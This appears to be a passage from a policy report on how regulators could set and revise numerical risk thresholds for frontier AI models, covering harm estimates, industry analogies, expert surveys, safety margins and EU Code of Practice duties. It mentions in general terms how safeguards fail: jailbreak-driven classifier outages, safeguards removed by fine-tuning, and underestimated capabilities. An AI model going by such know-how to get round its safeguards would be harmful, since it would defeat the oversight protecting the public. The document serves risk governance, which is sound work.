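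It is also unsettled who should do the work. Some participants thought developers should produce the basic risk model and independent evaluators should challenge it. An organisation that helps a company build its risk model shouldn't audit it later. Others pointed to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the work of many independent research groups. However, the workshop paper notes that governments with an interest in low estimates have put pressure on that body, and AI companies would have a similar interest. Companies may also fear being sued if they disclose a danger before fixing it, so participants suggested legal protection for those that report in good faith.

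### False precision

These estimates look much more exact than they are. The estimate of $67.9 billion has three significant figures, but its baseline could be off by a factor of five and several other inputs are guesses. An official who sees the figure in a summary may never read the assumptions. More detail can make the problem worse, as some of the workshop's participants argued, because a complicated risk model looks more scientific but depends on more numbers that nobody has measured.

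Murray and colleagues reply that leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the uncertainty. A company that says its AI model gives attackers no "significant" help has also made an estimate, but one that nobody can prove wrong. If analysts predict a tenfold rise in damage and the damage stays the same, everyone can see that the analysts were wrong and look for the mistake. Numbers also help experts see where they disagree. Two specialists who both call a risk "serious" may discover that one expects ten attacks a year and the other a thousand.

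This is a good reason to do the calculation, but a weaker reason to put its result into a rule. Rounding the result would help, as would publishing a range or an order of magnitude instead of a single figure. The scenarios in a risk model cover only some of the ways an AI model could cause harm, so the workshop paper suggests that many current estimates are effectively lower bounds. A high estimate can therefore be a reason to act, but a low one doesn't establish that an AI model is safe.

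Some conclusions would also hold despite much larger errors than others. In the calculation by Anterola and colleagues, the added harm from a public service would stay above $1 billion a year even if they had overestimated it by a factor of 60. The added harm from vetted access would exceed $1 billion a year if their estimate were too low by a factor of just over three, and that estimate depends on exposure values that nobody has measured. A regulator could reasonably use the first result to ask for stronger safeguards on a public service, but should ask for an audit of the identity checks before relying on the second.

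## Choosing a threshold when there is no precedent

A regulator who has an estimate of harm still needs a limit to compare it with. The first limit is hard to choose because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often they happen, and no agreement on how much risk is acceptable. Better data would help with the estimate but wouldn't settle how much risk to accept. Two officials who both believed that a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of contributing to a billion-dollar attack could still disagree about whether to allow the model.

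A few quiet years say very little about how often catastrophes happen. Suppose they occur at random, at an average rate of λ per year. The chance of seeing none in three years is e^(−3λ). Setting this chance equal to 5%, as for the red team's failed attempts, gives the upper bound:

e^(−3λ) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05)/3 ≈ 1.0

Three years without a catastrophe show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about one per year. Few people would expect a catastrophe every year, but that belief has to rest on evidence beyond the record. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 per year would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, and companies replace their models every few months.

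The lack of agreement is a different kind of problem. AISI and the OECD discussed it at the 2025 AI Action Summit with people from AI companies and from the nuclear and aviation industries. According to the OECD's summary, setting a threshold means deciding "how safe is safe enough?", and expressing the answer as a probability can hide the value judgements in it. Koessler and colleagues identify three such judgements: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these.

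Regulators can still choose a first value, and there are at least six ways to do it.

### Borrowing from other industries

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours looks like the result of precise measurement. In fact, British regulators derived it from three rough figures while they were certifying Concorde, according to a history in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator:

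1. They put the probability of a severe accident at about one in a million per flight hour.
2. They estimated that 10% of those accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems, which gave one in 10 million.
3. They assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible system failures that could be catastrophic, and divided the total equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each.

The regulators assumed the figure of 100 failures instead of counting them, because adding up the probability of every hazard was impractical. The FAA has kept the limit because aircraft designed under it have proved acceptably safe in service. It warns that the limit isn't a target for the accident rate, and that meeting it isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

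American nuclear regulators had even less data. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 tried to calculate the probability of a meltdown, an accident that, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, "had never happened before". Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor, and Saul Levine, a government official, led the three-year project. They used fault trees to estimate the probability from those of smaller failures, but they had limited data on these too. Some officials at the Atomic Energy Commission, which both regulated and promoted nuclear power, hoped the results would prove that reactors were safe.

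The study's executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the data justified. Strong criticism led the NRC to set up an outside review in 1977 and later to disavow the summary. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* recounts how the reactor accident at Three Mile Island then restored the study's reputation. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits the study with having identified key weaknesses that led to the accident. The method had found real problems even though the probabilities in the summary were unreliable.

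The accident also led to the first official safety goals. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001) traces them to the recommendations of the presidential commission that investigated it. The NRC issued a version in 1983, evaluated it, and adopted the final one in 1986. Under the goals, a plant should add no more than 0.1% to people's other risks of accidental death, with a similar limit for cancer. If 1 person in 2,000 died in an accident each year, a plant could add at most 1 death per 2 million people a year. The goals weren't binding rules, but they influenced later regulatory decisions.

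The NRC chose 0.1% without a record of meltdowns by comparing reactors with risks that people already lived with. It left the harder job of estimating a reactor's actual risk to engineers. An AI regulator could do the same for cybercrime. With a baseline of $500 billion a year, a 0.1% limit would allow a model to add $500 million. The estimate by Anterola and colleagues for free public access to Claude Mythos Preview would be about 136 times this limit. For biological weapons, the regulator would first have to choose a baseline. This choice would matter far more than the percentage, because deliberate attacks have killed very few people and natural epidemics have killed millions.

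Aviation's reasoning transfers to general-purpose AI better than its specific numbers do. A flight hour is a natural unit of exposure, and general-purpose AI has no equivalent. Under a limit of one catastrophe per billion conversations, a service that handled a billion conversations a day could cause a catastrophe every day. Failures of aircraft parts also aren't deliberate, whereas an attacker stopped by one safeguard will try to get past another. Even in aviation, the FAA exempts evacuation equipment from the numerical analysis because too many factors can lead to an evacuation, and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. General-purpose AI poses a similar problem because many different factors can lead to harm.

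One participant at the summit replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That is a good argument for starting early, though a general-purpose model, unlike a reactor, has thousands of purposes rather than one main one.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI models in safety-critical and defence systems should meet the risk thresholds that already apply there. They accuse AI companies of replacing established safety methods with vague alternatives. Their case is strong when a model becomes part of a system that already has a limit. If an aircraft's controls may fail only once in a billion hours, the same limit should apply when the manufacturer puts a language model in them. But no existing limit covers a public chatbot that might help someone attack a hospital.

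The two-limit structure of British nuclear regulation may be more useful than any single figure. Koessler and colleagues report that it treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. An AI regulator could also set two limits, and require companies whose risk falls between them to reduce it as far as practicable. The regulator would then not have to claim that a model just under a single limit is safe and one just over it is not.

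### Using the harm figures in existing laws

Elected politicians have already agreed to California's figures of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A regulator who uses them therefore can't be accused of inventing a level of severity to suit a particular company.

Most of the disagreement will be about the missing probability. The experts' best estimate for the imaginary company's model is 1 in 1,000 per year for an attack costing over $1 billion. That risk is ten times too high if the limit is 1 in 10,000 but easily passes if the limit is 1 in 100, and the statute supports both limits equally well.

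The figures also rest on judgements that may not suit every danger or country. Treating 50 deaths as equivalent to $1 billion values each life at $20 million. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, point out that damage a rich country could afford may be catastrophic in a poorer one. For biology, Anterola and colleagues find that company thresholds focus on attacks with mass casualties, some of them far worse than COVID-19. A threshold based on those scenarios could miss an attack that killed 60 people, which California's law would count as catastrophic.

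### Comparing a model with those already released

Another approach is to allow a new model if it is no more dangerous than models people can already use. It assumes that withholding such a model would prevent little harm. The approach is convenient because testers can run the new model and an existing one through the same tasks without estimating how much damage either would cause.

The best objection is that small increases add up. If each release is allowed to be 10% more dangerous than the last, the tenth could be 2.6 times as dangerous as the starting point (1.1^10), and the twenty-fifth almost 11 times. Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope and consider it bad risk management, particularly for open-weight models. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so one bad release would permanently weaken the standard for everyone else.

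A regulator could prevent the drift by fixing the baseline at a certain date, as OpenAI does when it compares its models with the tools of 2021. But the comparison would then no longer measure how much difference this release would make. It also relies on the earlier models having been acceptable, when regulators may not have assessed them. The comparison is therefore better for deciding which models need more tests than for approving a release.

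### Acting on the first appearance of a capability

A regulator can also act as soon as a model does something dangerous that no earlier model could do. For example, one proposal would require stronger safeguards after a model first completes AISI's simulated company network in full. The argument is that a new ability makes past experience less reliable, so the company should now have to show that its safeguards are adequate.

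*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) lists several red lines that Chinese and Western scientists proposed in March 2024. One is that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. The Astra models may already have crossed this line, since both completed AISI's hardest range without human help. That depends on whether success on a simulated network, with safeguards off, proves that a model could cause such losses on a real one. The proposal didn't settle this question, and a regulator would have to settle it before a test first suggested that a model had crossed the line.

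The approach's main weakness is that the date of a first appearance depends on the test. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps on AISI's network, so if the designers had ended the test at step 16, the first completion would probably have come in February 2026 instead of April. The danger to real companies' networks would have been the same. Without a risk model, a first success also can't show that the remaining danger is too high.

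### Acting on a break in the trend

AI that speeds up AI research has no close historical parallel, and the harm could come from almost anything the faster progress makes possible. For this danger, Anterola and colleagues therefore watch the pace of progress instead of modelling particular disasters. Their premise is that faster progress gives defenders less time to prepare and researchers less time to understand new models. Their July 2026 proposal has three steps:

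1. Measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and can add new benchmarks when models master the old ones.
2. Calculate how fast a company's scores rose during a fixed period in the past, such as 2018–2024 or 2024 alone. This is the baseline rate, r₀.
3. Compare the company's newest leading model with one it released at least three months earlier, and calculate the rate of improvement, r, between them.

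In symbols, with C for a model's score and t for its release date:

r = (C_new − C_old) / (t_new − t_old)

The company crosses the threshold if r/r₀ is at least 5.

OpenAI's policy sets the threshold at AI that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's April 2026 policy referred to a doubling of the rate of progress, measured over a year. If "several months" means three, both amount to 12 extra months of progress. Five times the normal speed for three months adds (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 months, and twice the normal speed for a year adds (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 months. Google DeepMind's policy refers only to progress "substantially accelerating", which is compatible with either.

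Anterola and colleagues tried the rule on Claude Mythos Preview. It scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released 134 days earlier. That is 43.6 points per year. The baseline, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 16 points in 357 days, or 16.4 per year. The ratio of the two rates is 2.66, so Mythos Preview didn't cross the threshold, which would have required a gain of about 30 points.

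The baseline has to stay fixed. If the speed of progress doubled every year, it would be 32 times the original speed after five years, but a regulator who compared each year only with the previous one would never see more than a doubling.

Even with a fixed baseline, the rule can miss a long acceleration. If a company kept up the Mythos Preview rate for a year, it would gain about 20 extra months of progress (1.66 × 12), well above the 12 months in the companies' thresholds, but the ratio would never reach 5. Anterola and colleagues chose the least demanding version because they wanted a minimum that all three companies could accept. A regulator who wanted more protection could set a limit on the extra progress itself, whether it came from a short burst or a long acceleration.

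They acknowledge other limits. A jump in scores may come from more chips, with little help from AI, though they argue that it would be worrying whatever its cause. The rule also reacts late, because a model's score reflects progress made before that model could help with research. A company could hide an acceleration by delaying a release, so outsiders might need to test models that it uses only internally. The most serious objection is that danger doesn't require a sudden change, because models that improve at the usual pace will eventually be able to do things that no regulator should ignore.

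### Weighing the costs of error

A regulator can derive a threshold directly from the consequences of being wrong. Suppose the probability that a model is dangerous is p. If the regulator restricts a harmless model, society loses R, and if it allows a dangerous one, society loses M. The expected cost of restricting the model is (1 − p) × R, and the expected cost of allowing it is p × M. Restriction is the better choice when:

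p × M > (1 − p) × R

p > R / (R + M)

If missing a danger is 99 times as bad as restricting a model needlessly, the regulator should restrict a model when the probability that it is dangerous is at least 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. This means restricting some models that are probably harmless, just as people evacuate a building when an alarm goes off even though there is probably no fire.

The same rule gives different thresholds for different decisions. The costs in this table are invented:

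| Decision | Cost of acting needlessly | Cost of missing a danger | Act when the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a model under stricter rules | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
| Limit a new model to vetted users | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Withdraw a model that hospitals depend on | 1 | 9 | 10% |

The rule also shows who has to produce the evidence. If regulators believe before any test that 5% of comparable models are dangerous, the probability already exceeds a 1% threshold, and the company has to bring it down. The odds must fall from 1:19 to 1:99, which requires evidence about five times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one. If a clean red-team report is only twice as likely from a harmless model, one report isn't enough, but three independent ones would be.

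One objection is that nobody knows how large the losses are. If the loss from a missed danger is 9,999 instead of 99, the threshold drops from 1% to 0.01%. Someone who regards human extinction as an infinite loss would have to forbid every model with any chance of causing it, which makes the rule useless. The formula also assumes that a restriction prevents all the harm. If a competitor's model would cause half the harm anyway, the benefit of restricting falls from 99 to 49.5 and the threshold rises to about 2%.

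These problems limit how far regulators can rely on the exact percentage, but the calculation is still worth doing. By working through it, two officials who disagree about whether 1% is too strict may find that they agree on the danger but not on the cost of delay, which economists can study. Raman and colleagues would restrict the method's scope. They hold that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, but they want regulators to explain how to weigh benefits against substantial risks below that level.

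### What experts told the OECD

Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 experts for the OECD in September and October 2024, out of 379 they had invited. The experts rated 98 statements about thresholds from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They strongly supported the idea that thresholds should have a justification (1.42), but were much less enthusiastic about most of the particular ways to justify one:

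| Proposed basis | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds based on threat models | 1.05 |
| Risk thresholds based on expert opinion | 0.63 |
| Risk thresholds based on other safety-critical industries | 0.61 |
| Capability thresholds based on uplift studies | 0.61 |
| Risk thresholds based on cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| Capability thresholds based on risk thresholds | 0.54 |
| Compute thresholds based on scaling laws | 0.31 |
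| Risk thresholds based on the risks people accept in daily life | −0.02 |

The experts clearly favoured threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to harm. Threat models identify which capabilities matter, but they don't determine how much risk to accept. For that decision, the experts gave fairly weak and almost equal support to expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis. They also agreed that limits from other industries may not apply to AI (0.82).

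Working in the private sector seemed to affect some answers. Private-sector experts were neutral about deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (−0.08), while the others tended to agree (0.70). The size of this gap is uncertain because only about 130 people answered the questions on justification, and roughly a fifth of those who gave their sector worked in the private sector. The survey didn't ask whether statutory harm figures, first appearances or breaks in the trend could justify a threshold.

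Some participants questioned whether thresholds are the right tool. In a public consultation that accompanied the survey, one person objected to risk thresholds because "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". Others worried that companies would work towards the number instead of safety, or that thresholds for single models would miss dangers that arise when several AI systems interact. Schuett and colleagues admit that they never asked directly whether thresholds were appropriate, and that their long list of statements about thresholds may have implied that they were.

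Somebody will decide whether to release each model even if there is no threshold, and the company can then choose its standard after seeing the test results. The sceptics are right that a number can give false comfort, but the survey suggests a compromise in which exceeding a threshold leads to further examination, so that a wrong threshold doesn't by itself decide whether a model is released. The experts strongly agreed that companies should examine models that exceed a risk threshold further before release (1.49), but were exactly neutral on banning them automatically (0.00).

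### The Berkeley recommendations

Raman and colleagues argue that regulators should aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety, rather than wait for better data. They make recommendations for eight kinds of risk. Four are familiar from company policies: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, models acting without human oversight, and manipulation. The others are deception, toxic content, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. Unlike the catastrophic risks, discrimination happens often enough for regulators to measure.

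For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model would cross the threshold if it were substantially more useful to an attacker than the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals. "Substantial" means more than detectable. A 10% improvement in a plan's accuracy, for example, might be detectable without being substantial. If any measurable effect counted as intolerable, companies that test carefully would be at a disadvantage, because others could stay below the threshold by running studies too small to find an effect.

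They also suggest starting with the dangers that are hardest to defend against. A software company can often repair a flaw with an update, while new physical defences against a biological attack take longer and cost more. A regulator might therefore set a firm limit for biology first and adjust its cyber threshold as defences change. Some thresholds should apply to the model without its safeguards, because users can get around those safeguards or remove them by further training.

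These priorities are sensible, but the recommendations leave much of the hardest work undone. Raman and colleagues want thresholds specific enough for different evaluators to reach the same conclusion, yet two evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model is "substantially" more useful. One of their examples of a more precise threshold, for misinformation, refers to an increase in reach of "x%" and engagement above "y%", but someone still has to choose values for x and y.

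### Who has the standing to choose

The experts in the OECD survey preferred to have thresholds set by a panel that includes governments, companies, researchers, civil society and the people affected (1.08). They most opposed letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43), followed by letting companies set them now and governments later (−1.03). They were less opposed to governments setting them alone (−0.42). Under the EU Code of Practice, each company defines its own risk tiers, which is closer to the company-only option the experts liked least.

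The main reason is conflict of interest, which the experts saw as a serious problem for setting thresholds (1.54). Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, compare AI with food and medicines, where manufacturers don't make the final decision on whether their own products are safe. They object that Google alone decided where to set its cyber threshold, whether Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed it and what to do next. They also don't count industry-wide bodies as independent if the leading AI companies provide nearly all their funding.

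*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports another survey, in which 76 experts considered limits set by a third party that would trigger an immediate halt. Between 51% and 78% agreed that these limits would effectively reduce risk, depending on the type of risk. But Uuk and colleagues had asked them to assume that the limits were legally binding and well executed, and that regulators were competent. The result is evidence that such limits could work, but it provides little evidence about whether today's regulators are ready to run them.

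A mixed panel may not solve the problem. Khlaaf and Myers West think AI safety organisations and companies have both taken life-and-death decisions away from democratic institutions, so a panel made up mainly of those two groups would not satisfy them. Some participants in the OECD survey had the opposite worry, that the public knows too little about the technology to contribute much.

People need technical knowledge to decide which cyber range to use or how many times to run it, but not to say how many deaths they would tolerate or how much delay they would accept to prevent them. Legislators or a public regulator could therefore set the acceptable probability and severity after a consultation, and specialists could translate them into tests. Companies should take part, since they know their models best, but the regulator has to be able to overrule them. When the NRC consulted on its safety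 goals, many commenters from the nuclear industry said that 0.1% was too strict and asked for 1%, but the NRC kept 0.1%.

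## Safety margins and the revision of thresholds

A company that waits until a test shows its model at the limit will probably act too late. The test may have understated what the model can do, and people may find better ways to use the model before anyone tests it again. Companies therefore have to act while the measured result is still below the limit by some distance, called the safety margin.

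The EU Code of Practice requires a margin whenever a company judges whether a systemic risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of that part of the Code, lists what the margin has to allow for:

- **Change in the source of the risk**, such as a model that becomes more capable after the assessment.
- **Error in the assessment.** Testers may have failed to bring out the model's full ability, or similar assessments may have turned out to be inaccurate.
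- **Failure of safeguards**, which people may get around, switch off or undermine.

The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" for the risk but doesn't specify its size, so two companies with the same limit could start to act at very different points. Each company has to give details of its margins in the report it sends to the AI Office before release, so the Office could at least see the difference.

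### Calculating an alert level

For a capability threshold, a company can turn the first two items into a subtraction:

alert level = limit − expected growth before the next test − elicitation gap − measurement error

The elicitation gap is the amount by which testers probably underestimate the model. Measurement error is the chance variation in its score.

Suppose a company measures hacking ability on a scale from 0 to 100 and sets its limit at 60. Scores have been rising by 2 points a month and the company tests every four months, so it allows 8 points for growth. It allows 5 points for the elicitation gap and 5 for measurement error:

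60 − 8 − 5 − 5 = 42

A model that scores 41 may really be capable of 51 and could reach 59 by the next test. That is still below the threshold, so the company can wait. A model that scores 43 could reach 61, which is above the threshold, so the company has to act now, for example by testing again sooner or strengthening its safeguards.

This subtraction assumes that all the errors occur at once. Statisticians often combine independent random errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which would reduce the last two allowances from a combined 10 points to about 7 and raise the alert level to 45. But simple subtraction is safer here because the elicitation gap isn't random. Weak testing nearly always makes a model look less capable than it is.

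The gap is also the hardest term to estimate, since nobody knows what a perfect tester would have found. The Code's reference to the accuracy of past assessments suggests that the company can compare its first score for each earlier model with the best score anyone later got from it. Suppose the differences for five models were 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11 points. The average of 5 gives the alert level of 42, but the worst case of 11 would lower it to 36. For a severe danger, the worst case is the better choice because one badly underestimated model could be enough to cause the harm.

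If the margin is wide, the company will take precautions with some models that are far below the limit. It can narrow the margin by testing better. Halving the gap and the measurement error would raise the alert level from 42 to 47, and testing every month instead of every four months would raise it to 48. This gives the company a useful incentive to improve its tests, provided that someone outside the company checks the estimates. Otherwise the company could raise the alert level just by claiming that its tests had improved.

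Safeguards need a separate calculation. Suppose a filter stops 99.9% of harmful requests in tests, but is out of action 2% of the time because of software faults and new jailbreaks. The share of harmful requests that gets through is:

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 2.1%

That is 21 times the rate in the tests. Even a filter that worked perfectly the rest of the time would let through 2%, so the company would gain much more from preventing outages than from improving the test result. Outages can also last for months, as with the eleven-month gap Anthropic discovered in its classifiers.

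### When progress jumps

The allowance for growth is only as accurate as the trend used to calculate it. In its *Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released broadly 67 days before Fable 5.2. Epoch AI had calculated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the record should have risen by about 2.6 points in 67 days, but it rose by 5.

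A regulator who set a margin on this index and tested every four months would have allowed about 4.7 points for growth, but a single release exceeded that allowance in just over two months.

In the invented example, growth at twice the usual rate would be 4 points a month. The model that scored 41, but may be capable of 51, could then reach the limit after two and a quarter months. The next test would come more than seven weeks later, when the model could be at 67.

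One jump doesn't prove that the trend has changed. These two records also belong to different companies, so they show how the frontier moved rather than how fast either company was improving. A general index is also a weak guide to any particular ability. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the index, but Hong found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that neither met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on real tasks from its work. A company that wants a margin for hacking should therefore estimate growth from hacking tests.

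The company could also plan for the fastest growth it has seen instead of the average. At 4 points a month, the alert level would fall from 42 to 34, and the company would have to take precautions with many more harmless models. Testing more often is a less burdensome form of protection. If the company tests every month, a doubling of the growth rate adds 2 unexpected points between tests instead of 8. But no regular schedule is frequent enough if the whole improvement arrives with one new model, so the company also has to test whenever something important about its models changes.

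### Trigger points and forecasts

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* calls such occasions trigger points. At each one, the company runs lighter tests, which can be automated and don't have to meet the standards for a full assessment. The company can define these points by time, training computation, stage of development, who has access, how much computation the model gets when answering, or the model's tools and permissions. If the results are worrying, the company broadens its assessment or starts a full one.

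For example, a company might test a model every four weeks, whenever its training computation has grown by a quarter, and before giving it internet access. The four-week test would pick up slow changes, such as better prompting, while the computation trigger would pick up a fast training run. The company chooses its own trigger points but has to justify them. A light test has to be difficult enough to show whether the model has improved.

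For every risk that has tiers, the Code also requires the company to estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached. The company may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

The main use of a forecast is to show when work on safeguards has to begin. A model that scores 42 would reach 60 in nine months if it gained 2 points a month, but in four and a half months at twice that rate. If the safeguards for the next tier take six months to build, a company that plans only for the slower case may not have them in time. A forecast can also affect a release, because under Measure 4.2 a company that can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable must act before it goes ahead, even if the risk is acceptable today.

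A company has reasons to forecast a late date, because an early one means paying for safeguards sooner and may alarm the regulator. The Code lets companies draw on forecasts and surveys they produce with other providers. Pooling estimates would make it harder for one optimistic company to determine the result, and could let companies contribute without revealing their own plans.

The obvious place to organise a joint forecast is the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the taskforce's job as helping companies apply the Code coherently, but announces no joint forecast. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), an account of the July meeting, doesn't mention one either. The participants' safety discussion covered how to use data from released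 models and what a company may do when a competitor releases an unsafe one. The Code's provision for shared forecasts has therefore not yet led to a published figure that a regulator could use to set a safety margin.

### Monitoring and yearly reviews

After release, the company must collect evidence on whether the risk is still acceptable and use its best efforts to collect evidence for its forecasts. The Code's examples include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find flaws, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. At the July meeting, the AI Office explained how information about actual use can complement pre-release tests.

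Outside testers may provide the most useful evidence for the margin. The Code requires companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models also applies to this requirement. If the company scored a model at 41 and outside testers later get a score of 52, the elicitation gap was at least 11 points, more than double the 5 points in the example margin. The company should then lower its alert level for other models it tested the same way.

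This evidence is useful only if the testers can report it. The Code forbids companies from retaliating against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately accessing users' data unlawfully. A company can normally delay publication for up to 30 business days after it learns of a finding, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. But the requirement to admit an "adequate number" of evaluators is vague, and a company that admitted two could claim to have met it.

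The company must also review its whole safety framework at least every 12 months after it puts a model on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework no longer works, for instance after a serious incident or near miss involving its own model or a similar one. The review covers the next 12 months and any occasions when the company broke its own rules. When the company changes the framework, it must record how and why in a changelog, and give the AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days of confirming it.

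A yearly review would be too slow on its own. At 2 points a month, scores rise by 24 points in a year, which is more than the 18-point margin in the example. The early reviews are therefore more important for safety, but they depend on the company recognising that something has gone wrong.

### Fixed and movable thresholds

A threshold doesn't really constrain a company that can rewrite it after seeing a test result. The company may sincerely believe the old threshold was too strict, but it also wants to sell the model, and outsiders can't tell which reason led to the change. Fixed thresholds also help companies plan, because training runs take months and are expensive.

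Any threshold tied to today's tests and technology will become outdated. Developers get more capability from the same computation, attackers learn new methods, and defenders repair old weaknesses. Some of these changes make the original threshold too lenient, and others make it too strict. A regulator who refuses every revision will eventually enforce a threshold that nobody would still choose, and companies will have good arguments for ignoring it.

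Some thresholds have an exception that works like an automatic revision. According to CADE, the July meeting discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a company may consider advancing its models' capabilities because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe model. These clauses have the same weakness as a baseline that includes competitors' models, because the least careful developer can loosen the threshold for everyone else. The AI Office told the companies to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This is sensible, but it leaves open who decides which circumstances are exceptional.

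### The ageing compute threshold

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations has become outdated. When the Code came out in July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter published a statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. They had assumed that the rules on systemic risk would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They wrote that the threshold may have been right when it applied to a handful of models, but that estimates suggested hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years.

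Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, when technical progress makes it necessary. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission hadn't committed to one. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months. The Commission's edition of Article 51 still gives the same figure.

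Whether the Commission should raise the threshold depends on what the threshold is for. The chairs want the rules to cover only the most advanced models, as the Act's definition of systemic risk implies. On this view, the Commission should raise the threshold because 10^25 operations falls further behind the frontier as companies train larger models. But a regulator who cares about a fixed level of danger would not raise it for that reason. Suppose better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a model trained with 10^25 operations would be as capable as one that originally needed 8 × 10^25. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would then exempt models as capable as one that originally needed almost 8 × 10^26 operations, far above the first threshold.

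The imaginary company's model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, so a threshold of 10^26 would remove its automatic classification, even though it beat every earlier model on the cyber benchmark.

Besides a higher compute threshold, the chairs suggested that the Commission could create a fast way for companies to contest a classification, add criteria based on capabilities, or state that it will enforce the rules only for risks specific to the frontier. Capability criteria are the most promising option. The Commission could raise the compute threshold and require a few cheap tests for dangerous abilities from models between the old threshold and the new one. This would exempt most ordinary models from the full set of duties while still identifying the unusual ones.

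Leaving the threshold unchanged also has a drawback, because if the AI Office has to supervise hundreds of models, it will have less time for the most dangerous ones. The chairs thought the office's safety unit needed 100 staff even though they expected few companies to fall under the rules.

### Anthropic's missing cyber category

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a category for models that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks. Anthropic acknowledged that these might pose serious risks, but wrote that "the exact Capability Threshold and the Required Safeguards are not clear at present". Anterola and colleagues point out that version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026 without settling the question. They add that Anthropic continued to evaluate its models' cyber abilities, but the policy did not commit it to applying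 safeguards in response to the results. The version in force since July has no cyber threshold either.

Anthropic removed from its policy a public acknowledgement that it still had to make a decision. It had never set a limit, so it did not move one in order to release a model. The timing was unfortunate, though, because the question became urgent only two months later, when Claude Mythos Preview became one of the first models to complete AISI's simulated company network.

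According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes. Anthropic also still reports on cyber abilities. The models' system card covers them in a separate chapter from the evaluations under the Responsible Scaling Policy, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

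This is evidence that a company can take a danger seriously without a formal threshold. Working safeguards without a threshold may even be better than poor safeguards with one. But an outsider can't use the Responsible Scaling Policy to predict which cyber ability would lead Anthropic to restrict its next model, or to object if Anthropic relaxed the restrictions on this one.

Other rules fill part of the gap. Anthropic's separate framework for California's law covers cyber offence, and the company has also signed the EU Code, which requires measurable tiers for that risk. Anthropic can drop the category from its voluntary policy but must still address cyber offence while it remains a signatory.

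### What a revision procedure needs

A procedure for revising thresholds must let a regulator or company correct a bad threshold, but not abandon one because it is inconvenient. At a minimum, they should publish their reasons, including what has changed since the last version, who proposed the revision and which models it would affect. The Code's changelog covers the "how and why", but independent researchers can't challenge the reasoning if only the AI Office sees the changelog. Companies can explain why they changed a threshold while withholding details that would help an attacker.

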